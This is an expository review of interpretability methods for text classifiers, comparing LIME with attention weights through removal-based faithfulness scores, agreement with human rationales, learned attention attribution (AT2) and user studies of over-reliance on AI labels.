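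Broken sentences alone can't explain LIME's surprisingly low ROC-AUC of 0.255, an average over 30 runs that was precise to within 0.002. If broken text merely added noise, the score would be close to 0.5, but at 0.255 LIME ranks words outside the rationale above words inside it about three times out of four. Partition SHAP also removes tokens, yet it stays above 0.5 on all three collections, while LLiMe writes fluent text and falls below 0.5 on all three.

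A likelier cause is that LIME explained the wrong label. This is an inference from the numbers, and Mihaila and colleagues don't discuss it. They used the LIME package with its default settings, so it explained label 1. In CoLA, 1 means "acceptable", but all the test sentences were unacceptable, so every score would have the wrong sign. In a widely used version of HateXplain, 1 means "normal", and the test included no normal posts. In SST-2, 1 means "positive", which was right for half of the sentences, so the errors would pull the average towards 0.5.

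LIME's three scores fit this pattern. If it is the cause, reversing the signs on CoLA would turn 0.255 into 0.745, well above LIME-LLM's 0.598. Until someone reruns LIME for the predicted label, the reported gains of 34 to 135% over LIME are weak evidence that natural copies improve explanations. The comparison with Integrated Gradients doesn't have this problem, but the differences are much smaller. The experiment didn't include attention, so it can't show whether LIME-LLM is a better substitute for attention than LIME is.

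### Another word instead of no word

Fluent replacements also change what a score means. Deletion asks how the classifier would respond if a word were absent. Kim and colleagues state openly that they ask a different question, namely how it would respond to other tokens in the word's place. Suppose a classifier gives these outputs for the invented review:

| Ending of the review | Probability of positive | Fall from the original |
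|---|---|---|
| the acting is wonderful | 0.90 | – |
| the acting is | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| the acting is good | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| the acting is dreadful | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The measured effect of "wonderful" is 0.30, 0.04 or 0.80, depending on the comparison. All three numbers are correct, but none isolates the effect of the word itself. The first includes the classifier's reaction to an unfinished sentence, while the other two include the effect of the new word's meaning.

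In LIME-LLM, the score also depends on how many copies are written to change the label. If "good" and "dreadful" each replace "wonderful" in half of the copies, the average fall is 0.42. If "dreadful" appears in only a quarter of them and "good" in the rest, it is 0.23. Mihaila and colleagues chose the even split, much as the bandwidth has to be chosen in LIME, and a user has to know the split to interpret the size of a score.

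Sometimes the user needs a comparison with another word. Nguyen (2025) gives the example of changing "bad" to "great" in "It is a bad movie", which turns the prediction from negative to positive. A developer who wants to know which edits would flip a label learns more from this pair than from the output for "It is a movie". Someone who wants to know how much the classifier relied on "bad" still has to choose what to compare it with, and should report that choice with the score.

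## Scores for LIME and attention from word removal and human annotation

The most direct way to compare LIME with attention is to apply both to the same classifier and score the words they select. Researchers have measured how the prediction changes after removing the highest-scored words (comprehensiveness) or keeping only those words (sufficiency). They have also counted how many of the selected words annotators had marked. LIME usually does better on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, while results on agreement with annotators are mixed.

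### Four hate speech classifiers

Mathew and colleagues trained classifiers to label the roughly 20,000 HateXplain posts as hateful, offensive or normal. These included BERT, with the final layer's CLS weights as its attention scores, and BiRNN-Attn, a recurrent network with a single attention layer. They also trained a second version of each, with "HateXplain" in its name, to make its attention weights resemble the human rationales. For the removal scores, they used the top five words from each method.

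Token F1 in the table combines precision, the share of selected tokens that annotators had marked, with recall, the share of marked tokens that the method selected.

| Classifier | Method | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN-Attn | Attention | 0.369 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| BiRNN-Attn | LIME | 0.386 | 0.308 | −0.075 |
| BiRNN-HateXplain | Attention | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
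| BiRNN-HateXplain | LIME | 0.407 | 0.343 | −0.075 |
| BERT | Attention | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT-HateXplain | Attention | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT-HateXplain | LIME | 0.452 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

Mathew and colleagues conclude that LIME seems to be more faithful than attention. LIME scores better on sufficiency for all four classifiers and on comprehensiveness for three. Attention leads on comprehensiveness for ordinary BERT, but only by 0.011, which may be chance. If the difference between the methods varies from post to post with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error over the roughly 1,900 test posts is about 0.007. LIME's lead of 0.049 on sufficiency is much too large to be chance under the same assumption. So for ordinary BERT, removing either method's words hurts the prediction about equally, but LIME's words are better at producing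 the prediction on their own.

A sufficiency of −0.075 means that the recurrent network was more confident when given only LIME's five words than when given the whole post. This is possible because LIME's scores are signed, so it can leave out words that lower the probability of the label.

LIME and attention each have the higher token F1 for two of the classifiers, and both do much better than chance. Five random words from an average post, in which 5.5 of 23.4 tokens are marked, would have a token F1 of about 0.22. LIME's good result here makes it seem even more likely that its ROC-AUC of 0.336 on HateXplain posts in the LIME-LLM study came from explaining the wrong label.

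### Seven datasets with a random baseline

DeYoung and colleagues ran the same comparison on the seven ERASER datasets and included random word scores. For five datasets, their classifier passed the text through BERT, a recurrent network and then an attention layer, and the attention scores come from that layer rather than BERT's own heads. They averaged the removal scores over the benchmark's five cut-offs.

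| Dataset | Comp., attention | Comp., LIME | Comp., random | Suff., attention | Suff., LIME | Suff., random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC (questions about a passage) | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 | 0.052 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.217 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
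| e-SNLI (language inference) | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

LIME beats attention on both measures in every row. It also does so on the other two datasets, Evidence Inference and BoolQ, whose documents, at thousands of tokens, were too long for BERT.

Some of the attention scores were only slightly better than the random baseline, or worse. On FEVER, removing the words with the most attention lowered the probability by 0.037, compared with 0.034 for random words. On e-SNLI, keeping only the high-attention words preserved the prediction less well than keeping random ones.

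Film reviews are the exception, and they are the only ordinary single-text classification task in the table. Attention is far better than random on both measures there, and its sufficiency is almost the same as LIME's. The HateXplain posts are also single texts, and LIME's lead in comprehensiveness on them was at most 0.076. The very large gaps, such as 0.437 against 0.105, come from tasks that combine two texts, so they probably overstate how much a developer with a sentiment classifier would gain by switching to LIME.

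### Agreement with annotators

DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement with human rationales using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is higher when the words annotators marked are near the top of the ranking.

| Dataset | Attention | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Film reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
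| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

Attention scores highest on five of the seven datasets, which DeYoung and colleagues read as a sign that it may be plausible without being faithful. But its two most impressive results, on Evidence Inference and BoolQ, are probably artefacts. This is an inference from the reported numbers, and DeYoung and colleagues don't discuss it. If a method gives every token in an Evidence Inference article the same score, its precision-recall curve has only two points: a precision of 0.014 at full recall, and a precision of 1 at zero recall, which software adds by convention. The area under a straight line between them is $(1+0.014)/2=0.507$, almost exactly the reported 0.506. The same calculation gives 0.537 for BoolQ, close to the reported 0.525. Attention weights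 spread over thousands of tokens could easily be so small that many are tied.

Without these two datasets, attention leads on three and LIME on two. On CoS-E, attention is barely above random and LIME is below it.

Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues found a much clearer result in LIME's favour in *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference* (2019). Their recurrent network predicted whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from a first, the premise. To explain a prediction, they either selected every word whose attention weight exceeded a threshold or ran LIME once on each sentence. They compared the selected words with the words people had highlighted.

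| Method | Premise F1 (%) | Hypothesis F1 (%) | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 19.6 | 39.9 | 0.01 |
| Attention with extra training terms | 22.2 | 57.8 | – |
| LIME | 53.7 | 61.6 | 64 |
| Tagger trained on human highlights | 55.7 | 65.4 | 0.02 |

LIME came within four points of a model trained on the annotators' highlights, while attention did worse than a method that marks every word. Annotators highlighted about 18.5% of premise words and 35.2% of hypothesis words, so marking every word would give F1 scores of about 31% and 52%.

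The extra training terms in the second row use no human highlights. They push the network to concentrate its attention on a few words, with at least one weight close to one and at least one close to zero. This helped a lot on the hypothesis but hardly at all on the premise.

The network's design may partly explain attention's failure. In Thorne and colleagues' formula, only the last hidden state of each sentence enters the final layers, multiplied by its own attention weight. The weights of all the other words then affect the label only by changing the total that the network divides by. The formula may be shorthand for the usual weighted sum, but if it is literal, we should not expect those weights to mark the reasons for the label. Thorne and colleagues report no removal scores, so their study compares only plausibility.

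Attention did better on clinical coding, where a classifier reads a hospital discharge summary and assigns codes for diagnoses and procedures. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) compared attention with LIME, other removal methods and gradient methods on 61 test summaries in which annotators had marked the evidence for each code. It reports that attention and AttInGrad, the paper's own combination of attention with gradients, outperformed the other methods in plausibility and faithfulness. The main results table gives figures for the gradient methods but not for LIME. With an ordinarily trained classifier, attention had an F1 of 36.6%, compared with 31.6% for gradient times input and 41.5% for AttInGrad.

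The classifier's separate query for each code probably helped attention, because it gives each code its own attention weights. The length of discharge summaries probably helped too. They can contain thousands of words, so LIME would have to estimate thousands of coefficients from its few thousand copies.

Even here, the quality of the attention explanations varied about three times as much as that of the gradient explanations when Edin and colleagues trained the classifier ten times with different random seeds. In the worse runs, much of the attention weight fell on punctuation and similar tokens, which make up 32.2% of the text but only 5.8% of the marked evidence. Setting these tokens' scores to zero raised attention's F1 from 36.5% to 40.2%. Edin and colleagues suspect that the earlier layers store information about the text at these positions, and that the choice of position changes between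 runs because training does not penalise it.

### Attention trained on human rationales

Developers can make attention more plausible by training it to match human rationales. In the HateXplain experiment, this raised the token F1 of the recurrent network's attention from 0.369 to 0.506. Comprehensiveness barely changed, from 0.278 to 0.281, and sufficiency got worse. LIME's token F1 on the same two classifiers rose only from 0.386 to 0.407. If the network had learned to rely on the words that people marked, LIME's score should have improved more. The training seems to have changed the attention weights more than it changed which words the network relies on.

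Edin and colleagues found the same pattern. Training on marked evidence raised F1 from 36.6% to 42.2% for attention, but only from 31.6% to 32.0% for gradient times input. They hypothesise that such training mainly corrects attention's weaknesses as an explanation and barely changes the model's underlying logic.

For BERT, the training made attention a worse explanation. Its token F1 fell from 0.497 to 0.411, and its sufficiency rose from 0.057 to 0.160, the worst value in the HateXplain table. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) reports better results with the e-SNLI highlights. On the hypothesis, its supervised attention weights beat the earlier baselines, which included the LIME result from Thorne and colleagues, by 3.1 points of F1. This improvement shows that attention can overtake LIME in plausibility after training on highlights,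 but not that it is more faithful.

Qureshi and colleagues extended this kind of training to other explanation methods. They trained a separate classifier for each method, adding a penalty for the difference between the classifier's explanation and the human rationale. They used the English HateXplain posts and the roughly 6,500 posts in BullySent, which are in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The table shows their results when each method selects a fixed number of top words. "Drop" is the fall in the classifier's confidence after removing those words.

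| Method used in training and scoring | English token F1 | English drop | Hinglish token F1 | Hinglish drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Attention | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Each row of the table describes a different classifier, so the table doesn't compare two explanations of the same model. Attention's plausibility score is three times LIME's in English and half of LIME's in Hinglish. A high score for attention could mean that attention is a good explanation, that its weights are easy to train, or that the penalty produced a classifier that behaves differently. Attention is certainly easier to train, because its weights are part of the network, while the standard LIME package passes no gradients back to the classifier.

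To save time, LIME also used only 128 perturbed texts per explanation instead of the default 5,000, which makes the random errors in its scores about six times as large. This noise, along with LIME's whole-word scores, may contribute to its near-zero or negative rank correlations with the other methods. Attention and gradient times input had a correlation of about 0.45 with each other.

### Why removal scores favour LIME

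Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test LIME on almost the task for which it was fitted, since they too remove words and record the change in the output. The advantage is easy to derive for a classifier that the surrogate model matches perfectly, so that its output for every copy is $\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_j z_j$. For a set of words $r$,

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=\sum_{j\in r}\beta_j,\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\sum_{j\notin r}\beta_j$$

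For a linear classifier, the $k$ words with the largest coefficients have the highest comprehensiveness and the lowest sufficiency of any set of $k$ words. LIME would select exactly these words if it estimated the coefficients without error, so no other method could score better. Real classifiers are not linear and LIME's coefficients contain sampling errors, so attention can still score better, as it narrowly did on comprehensiveness for BERT.

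LIME's signed weights give it a further advantage on comprehensiveness. Suppose removing "wonderful" from a positive review lowers the probability by 0.30, removing "acting" lowers it by 0.10, removing "slow" raises it by 0.25, and these effects add. The two most influential words are "wonderful" and "slow", but removing both lowers the probability by only 0.05, while removing "wonderful" and "acting" lowers it by 0.40. An attention display that correctly highlighted the two most influential words would therefore score poorly, while LIME would score well if the researcher ranked its words by signed weight. Comprehensiveness measures how well a method finds the words that support the label, rather than all the words that influence the prediction.

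Like LIME, the test also runs the classifier on unnatural inputs. If deleting "is" from "the acting is wonderful" lowers the predicted probability only because the remaining fragment is ungrammatical, LIME still gives "is" a positive score. Comprehensiveness then removes "is", the probability falls for the same reason, and LIME's mistaken score appears correct. A random baseline measures how much deleting words lowers the probability on average, but it can't detect an error tied to a particular word.

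LIME's advantage from removing words doesn't fully explain attention's lower scores. The simple gradients that DeYoung and colleagues tested remove no words, yet they had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets. Someone who wants to know what would happen if certain words were missing also has good reason to prefer a method designed to answer that question. But the size of LIME's lead is doubtful, because LIME and the test both work by removing words.

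Removal scores are also unsuitable for comparing different classifiers, as Edin and colleagues warn about the version that averages over several cut-offs. Suppose two classifiers both give their predicted label 0.90 on the full text, but removing words can lower this only to 0.60 for the first and to 0.10 for the second. Comprehensiveness then can't exceed 0.30 for the first but can reach 0.80 for the second, even if the explanations are equally good. In the HateXplain table, one can therefore compare LIME with attention for the same classifier, but the higher comprehensiveness of BERT's attention (0.447, against 0.278 for BiRNN-Attn's) doesn't mean that it is more faithful. The drops that Qureshi and colleagues report have the same problem, because each comes from a separately trained classifier.

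### Why human rationales are an imperfect answer key

A faithful explanation gets a low agreement score if the classifier relies on words that no annotator would mark, such as "sequel" in the earlier example. In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) addressed this by changing the classifiers instead of the explanation methods.

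During training, Resck and colleagues also showed each classifier the human rationales by themselves and trained it to prefer them to random words from the same text. This made LIME's explanations substantially more plausible, usually with little loss of accuracy. The classifier can therefore be the cause of a low agreement score. Comparing LIME with attention on one classifier doesn't solve this problem, because if the classifier relies on the wrong words, the less faithful method may match the human rationales better.

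Edin and colleagues argue that when a model makes a mistake or uses irrelevant features, its explanation can look plausible only if it ignores the model's reasoning. They recommend first improving the faithfulness of explanations, and separately working to bring the model's reasoning closer to people's.

Annotators also disagree with one another. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the HateXplain rationales, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Researchers have to merge the annotators' marks before they can score explanations against them, and how they merge them can determine which method scores best.

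Suppose three people mark the reasons for a positive label in "Slow start, but the acting is wonderful". The first marks "wonderful", the second "acting" and "wonderful", and the third "the acting is wonderful". A majority vote keeps "acting" and "wonderful", while the union keeps all four marked words.

| Selected words | F1 against the majority | F1 against the union |
|---|---|---|
| acting, wonderful | 1.00 | 0.67 |
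| the, acting, is, wonderful | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Muscato and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on HateXplain with several kinds of merged rationales and scored their attention weights. With one training method, switching from majority rationales to the union raised one plausibility measure from 0.141 to 0.495 but lowered AUPRC from 0.745 to 0.239. The first measure counts a selection as correct only if it overlaps sufficiently with the human one. Whether the switch looks like an improvement therefore depends on the measure. The experiment used a single random seed, so some of the difference may be due to chance, but probably not all of it.

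Muscato and colleagues prefer soft rationales, which record the share of annotators who marked each word. In the example, "wonderful" would get 1, "acting" 0.67, and "the" and "is" 0.33 each. Soft rationales preserve the annotators' disagreement, but they still describe people's reasons rather than how the classifier reached its prediction.

Incomplete annotation is another problem. If a clinical summary mentions hypertension several times, the annotator may have marked only the first mention. By default, LIME gives all occurrences of a word the same score, so it would lose precision for every unmarked mention, even if the classifier used them all.

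### Attention trained to predict word removal

Instead of choosing between attention and word removal, a researcher can use removal to learn which attention heads are informative. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, call their version of this AT2. It scores a token, or a longer passage, $s$ by

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s)$$

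where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to $s$ while the model writes its answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is a learned coefficient for that head. Averaging the heads would amount to giving them all the same coefficient. AT2 can instead ignore heads that mostly attend to irrelevant tokens.

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed a random half of the tokens from each of 2,000 examples, 32 separate times, with the attention mask, so that the network could not use them. They then adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining tokens and the model's output. The same coefficients apply to every new text, whereas LIME learns a new coefficient for every word of every text.

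Their main comparison was with a linear surrogate fitted separately to each example. This surrogate is close to LIME, but it omits the distance weights and uses the Lasso to choose the words. They tested three language models on summarising news, answering questions and tracing an answer back to the model's written reasoning. They measured how much less likely the answer became after they removed the five highest-scored tokens or sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals.

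AT2 did about as well as surrogates fitted to many removals, and consistently better than gradients or averaged attention. Its advantage over averaged attention was especially large for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. In that model, the heads with large coefficients were mostly in the middle layers, while in the other two models they were spread throughout the network. Showing attention from only the last layer would leave out many of these heads.

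The training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, or about two minutes for a classifier that handles 500 texts per second. Afterwards, an explanation takes less time than half a run, whereas a fitted surrogate needs at least 32 runs for similar accuracy. The training saves computation overall after about 2,000 explanations compared with that surrogate, and would do so after only 13 compared with LIME's default of 5,000 runs per explanation.

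AT2's scores were also useful outside the removal tests. On questions that came with several passages, most of them irrelevant, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the highest-scored passages and asked the model again. The answers improved more than they did when a surrogate fitted to 32 removals chose the passages. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) similarly uses attention to predict the effect of blocking parts of an image.

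None of these experiments involved text classification, and AT2's design alone doesn't account for a classifier's opposing labels. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that attention contributes to the model's whole predicted distribution, not to one particular output. In a BERT classifier, the attention weights are the same for "positive" and "negative", so a single set of coefficients would give a word the same score for both labels. But removing the word must raise one label's probability by as much as it lowers the other's.

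Separate coefficients for each label could fix this if some heads mostly attend to praise and others to complaints. A head that attends to praise would then get a positive coefficient for the positive label and a negative one for the negative label. If the same heads attend to both, no coefficients can recover the signs, and LIME would keep that advantage.

Like LIME's scores, AT2's are additive, so they can't represent "not" reversing the effect of "good". AT2 also learns from removals, so the usual removal tests favour both methods. Unlike LIME, it needs access to the attention weights. Developers who have that access and many texts to explain could use AT2 to approximate LIME from attention with less computation, but they would first have to compare the two methods on held-out texts from their own classifier.

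## Studies of people using the explanations

To test whether explanations help people, researchers have shown participants highlighted words and asked them to guess a classifier's output, to tell a good classifier from a faulty one, or to label texts themselves. Removal scores and agreement with annotators don't measure whether an explanation helps anyone.

People can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of hotel reviews correctly and a person working alone labels 60% correctly. A reader who can tell the classifier's prediction from the highlight colours, and always copies it, guesses its output perfectly and reaches 90% accuracy, but accepts every mistake and never notices a fault in the classifier. Another reader notices that the classifier relies on an irrelevant word, stops trusting it and goes back to 60% accuracy by working alone, so this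 reader makes worse decisions despite understanding the classifier better. To do better than the classifier, a reader has to recognise which of its predictions are wrong, and word scores may not provide the knowledge needed to do that.

### Guessing the classifier's output

In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) showed crowdworkers film reviews and newsgroup posts with 10 or 20 highlighted words, and asked them to guess the label a small neural network had given each text, whether or not that label was correct. The table shows how often they guessed the network's label.

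| Source of the highlighted words | Film reviews | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 52.2% | 61.6% |
| LIME, 500 copies | 79.8% | 74.0% |
| LIME, 5,000 copies | 85.1% | 76.1% |
| Leave-one-out | 86.8% | 74.4% |
| Gradient | 85.1% | 79.0% |

With 5,000 altered copies of each text, LIME did about as well as the gradient, which takes far less computation. Texts the network misclassified are the best test, because workers who label the text themselves will guess the network's label wrong. When the network had called a positive film review negative, workers guessed correctly 35.5% of the time with ten random words and 74.8% of the time with ten words chosen by LIME.

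Nguyen also tested whether removal scores predict how often people guess correctly. The score was the average fall in probability as the top ten words were removed one by one, a measure close to comprehensiveness. For film reviews, its correlation with the share of workers who guessed correctly was between 0.15 and 0.37, depending on the label and on whether the network was right. For newsgroup posts, it ranged from −0.16 to 0.34. Removal scores therefore only weakly predict how useful the explanation of a particular text will be.

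Both the removal score and the accuracy of people's guesses drop when an explanation is mostly noise. When Nguyen replaced eight of the ten gradient words with random ones, the removal score fell from 0.263 to 0.041. Correct guesses on positive reviews that the network had labelled correctly fell from 94.0% to 73.6%.

Words that influenced the network can still mislead people. In one negative film review, the highlighted words included "quentin" and "clint", which the network had learned to associate with praise, and most workers guessed wrong. In another case, the network assigned a post from the atheism newsgroup to Christianity because of words such as "thank", "mail" and "question". The explanation did well on the removal test because removing only a few words changed the prediction, but the workers read the post and guessed atheism.

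In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) hid the text, so people had to rely on the explanation alone. They used convolutional networks, which detect short phrases, to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative and scientific abstracts as computer science, mathematics or physics. They compared LIME with several other methods, but not with attention. Across all their experiments, 367 crowdworkers judged the reviews and 121 people with degrees in relevant subjects judged the abstracts.

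In the guessing task, participants saw only the three highest-scored words or phrases. A method gained 1 point for a correct answer if the participant was confident and 0.5 if not, and lost the same amounts for wrong answers. LIME did best overall, averaging 0.69 on the reviews and 0.70 on the abstracts, compared with 0.06 and 0.07 for random words.

LIME still averaged 0.64 on texts the network misclassified, meaning people usually guessed the network's wrong label. This helps a developer who wants to know what the network did. But someone who sees the same words without checking the text may find the mistake convincing.

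In both studies, people saw an explanation of the text they were asked about. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) also tested whether explanations teach people to predict a classifier's output on other examples. According to *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants in this test saw explanations only while learning, not while predicting. LIME clearly helped with tabular data. None of the five methods clearly helped with text, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small benefit. So there is good evidence that the words LIME picks out reveal the classifier's output for the text they come from, but much less evidence that they teach people how it classifies new texts.

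### Spotting a faulty classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to choose between two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One was trained on the original posts, including misleading words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them about atheism. The other was trained on posts without many of these words. The first was more accurate on newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on religious and atheist web pages (57.3% against 69.0%).

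The participants were crowdworkers with basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning. They saw both classifiers' explanations of six posts, with up to six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to work better in the real world. Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with a "greedy" method that removes the most influential words until the label changes. They also compared random posts with posts selected to cover as many important words as possible, and recruited 100 people for each of the four combinations.

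In every condition, most people chose the better classifier. They did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and better with selected posts than with random ones. The experiment had no group without explanations, but anyone who relied on accuracy on the newsgroup posts would have chosen the wrong classifier.

In a second experiment, crowdworkers tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each saw ten posts with ten LIME words per post and marked the words that the classifier should ignore. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier once per person, without the words that person had marked, and showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more people. After a third round, they had 250 classifiers.

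Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the participants did not know these pages existed. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average, so repairing a classifier took just under 11 minutes. Selected posts again worked better than random ones, and led people to remove about 200 words instead of 157. But LIME supplied the words in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a simpler list of influential words would have worked as well.

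Ribeiro and colleagues also report experiments in which programs simulated the users. In one, the program chose between two random forests by treating ten artificial features as untrustworthy whenever they appeared in an explanation. This tests whether LIME exposes bad features to a reader who recognises all of them, but not whether real people would recognise them.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that people often don't pick out the better of two networks from their explanations. Participants saw the same text with highlights from a good network and a worse one, and chose the more reasonable of the two. With LIME, the average score was −0.02 on Amazon reviews and 0.03 on abstracts, where 0 is no better than guessing. On the reviews, no method did significantly better than highlighting random words. When two explanations seemed equally sensible, people tended to prefer the one with more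 highlighted text.

The kind of fault probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. A person who knows a little about religion can see that "Posting" is irrelevant to it. The worse Amazon network was undertrained, with one pass through the data instead of eight, and such a network may not rely on any obviously absurd words. Participants in the newsgroup study also saw six posts before choosing, while Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni asked for a judgement on each text. A LIME display can therefore reveal a fault that the reader can recognise, but a sensible-looking display is weak evidence that the classifier is sound.

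### LIME and attention side by side

Some tools show attention to ordinary users because it is fast. One is *RECAST* (Wright et al., 2021), which highlights the words that make a comment seem toxic. It uses attention partly because an explanation took 98.8 milliseconds, compared with 1.88 seconds for gradients. On 50 texts, both methods highlighted the main toxic words that annotators had marked. This supports the plausibility of the highlights but doesn't show that users make better decisions with them.

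Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) compared attention and LIME directly in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*. They asked 480 crowdworkers to each judge 20 hotel reviews as genuine or made up. Every review had ten highlighted words but no predicted label. The words came from BERT's last-layer attention, from LIME applied to the same BERT classifier, or from the coefficients of a linear SVM. Half of the participants first studied ten example reviews with highlights and correct answers.

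People made significantly better decisions with the words LIME picked out than with those picked out by attention weights. They did best with the words from the SVM, although it was less accurate than BERT (86.3% against 90.9%). Even after studying the examples, people were right only about 70% of the time.

Colour seriously confounds the comparison. LIME's words appeared in green or red, depending on whether they counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive". Attention has no sign, so all its words appeared in shades of blue. In a separate experiment with another 480 people, Lai and colleagues showed the SVM's words in both styles. People made significantly better decisions with green and red highlights than with blue ones, and blue highlights were not significantly better than no help. The colours could therefore account for much of LIME's lead over attention. The experiment did not show LIME's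 words in blue, which would have separated the effect of the colours from the effect of the words.

LIME's signed weights are an advantage over raw attention weights, though other methods also produce signed weights. The signs may also have helped people in a way that has little to do with understanding, because a reader who sees seven red words and three green ones in a review can guess that the classifier chose "deceptive" and copy its answer. This would explain why adding the predicted label to the green and red highlights brought no significant further improvement. Of the 320 people in that experiment who saw green and red highlights, some with additional help, only 26 did better than the classifier on their 20 reviews.

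Interviews also suggest that people struggled to understand the highlights. All 12 interviewees who had studied example reviews were confused about why certain words counted as deceptive, and several memorised words such as "Chicago". The word is a useful clue because people who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places. Someone who has only memorised "Chicago" can't apply this pattern to a review of a New York hotel.

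Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested people's decisions on harder cases, where the network was less than 70% confident and wrong half of the time. Participants saw the predicted label, the probabilities, and three words or phrases for and against the label, but not the text. With LIME, their scores averaged 0.02 on the reviews and −0.02 on the abstracts. On the reviews, their scores with LIME averaged 0.50 when the network was right and −0.45 when it was wrong. With random words, the averages were 0.53 and −0.43, so people seem to have followed the prediction whatever words they saw.

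Single words also lose their context. For one review, LIME listed "comfortably" as evidence for a positive label, but the reviewer had written that the handles "didn't fit comfortably". A method that shows whole phrases did better on the abstracts, averaging 0.17.

### Accepting wrong predictions

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, defines over-reliance as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or leaving a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. The study uses explanations written in sentences. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested both written explanations and highlighted text. Its 95 participants, about half of them trained tutors and the rest recruited online, judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. GPT-4 supplied the labels, highlights and written reasons, so the results apply to LIME and attention only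 by analogy.

Each participant judged 20 replies with each kind of display, and the AI mislabeled four of the 20. The table gives averages over all participants, calculated from the results for the two groups.

| Display | Correct decisions | Wrong decisions when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70.5% | 52.6% |
| Label only | 72.3% | 70.8% |
| Label and highlights | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| Label and written reasons | 73.7% | 77.4% |
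| Label, highlights and reasons | 74.9% | 77.9% |

Without help, people misjudged about half of the replies that the AI got wrong. Seeing the AI's wrong label raised their error rate on these replies by 18 percentage points. Adding written reasons raised it significantly further, while adding highlights had no significant effect. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved overall accuracy, and no group matched the AI's accuracy of 80%.

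These figures also show that decisions can improve on average while over-reliance gets worse. With labels and highlights, people judged about 85% of the replies correctly when the AI was right, up from 76% without AI. When the AI was wrong, they judged only 28% correctly, down from 47%. Overall accuracy still rose because the AI was right four times out of five. With a less accurate AI, the same behaviour would have lowered it.

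Chen and colleagues may have encouraged some of this trust by making sure that the AI's first five suggestions in each condition were correct. Tutors also spent longer on each reply with highlights (11.1 seconds) than with the label alone (5.9 seconds), as did the other participants (12.6 and 6.9 seconds).

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier work in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if they made checking the AI's advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Highlights save little effort in a short reply that people can read in seconds. They might help more in a long document, if they lead the reader to the passage that shows whether the AI is right.

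### Unreadable words in right-to-left languages

*When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, from September 2026, examines LIME and SHAP charts for classifiers that detect hateful or offensive posts in Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu. The scores were correct, but Matplotlib, the software that draws the charts, garbled the words next to them. Versions up to 3.10.8 put the letters in the wrong order. They also failed to join the letters of Arabic, Persian and Urdu, which change shape depending on their neighbours. As a result, a moderator could see that some word had a large score but not which word it was.

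To measure the damage, the study drew 200 words per language as chart labels and had text-recognition software read them. The character error rate is the number of single-letter edits needed to turn the software's reading into the original word, divided by the word's length. If "acting" was read as "gnitca", the rate would be 1. The study then repeated the test with its own correction, SHAP-RTL, which draws each label separately with the right letter shapes and order.

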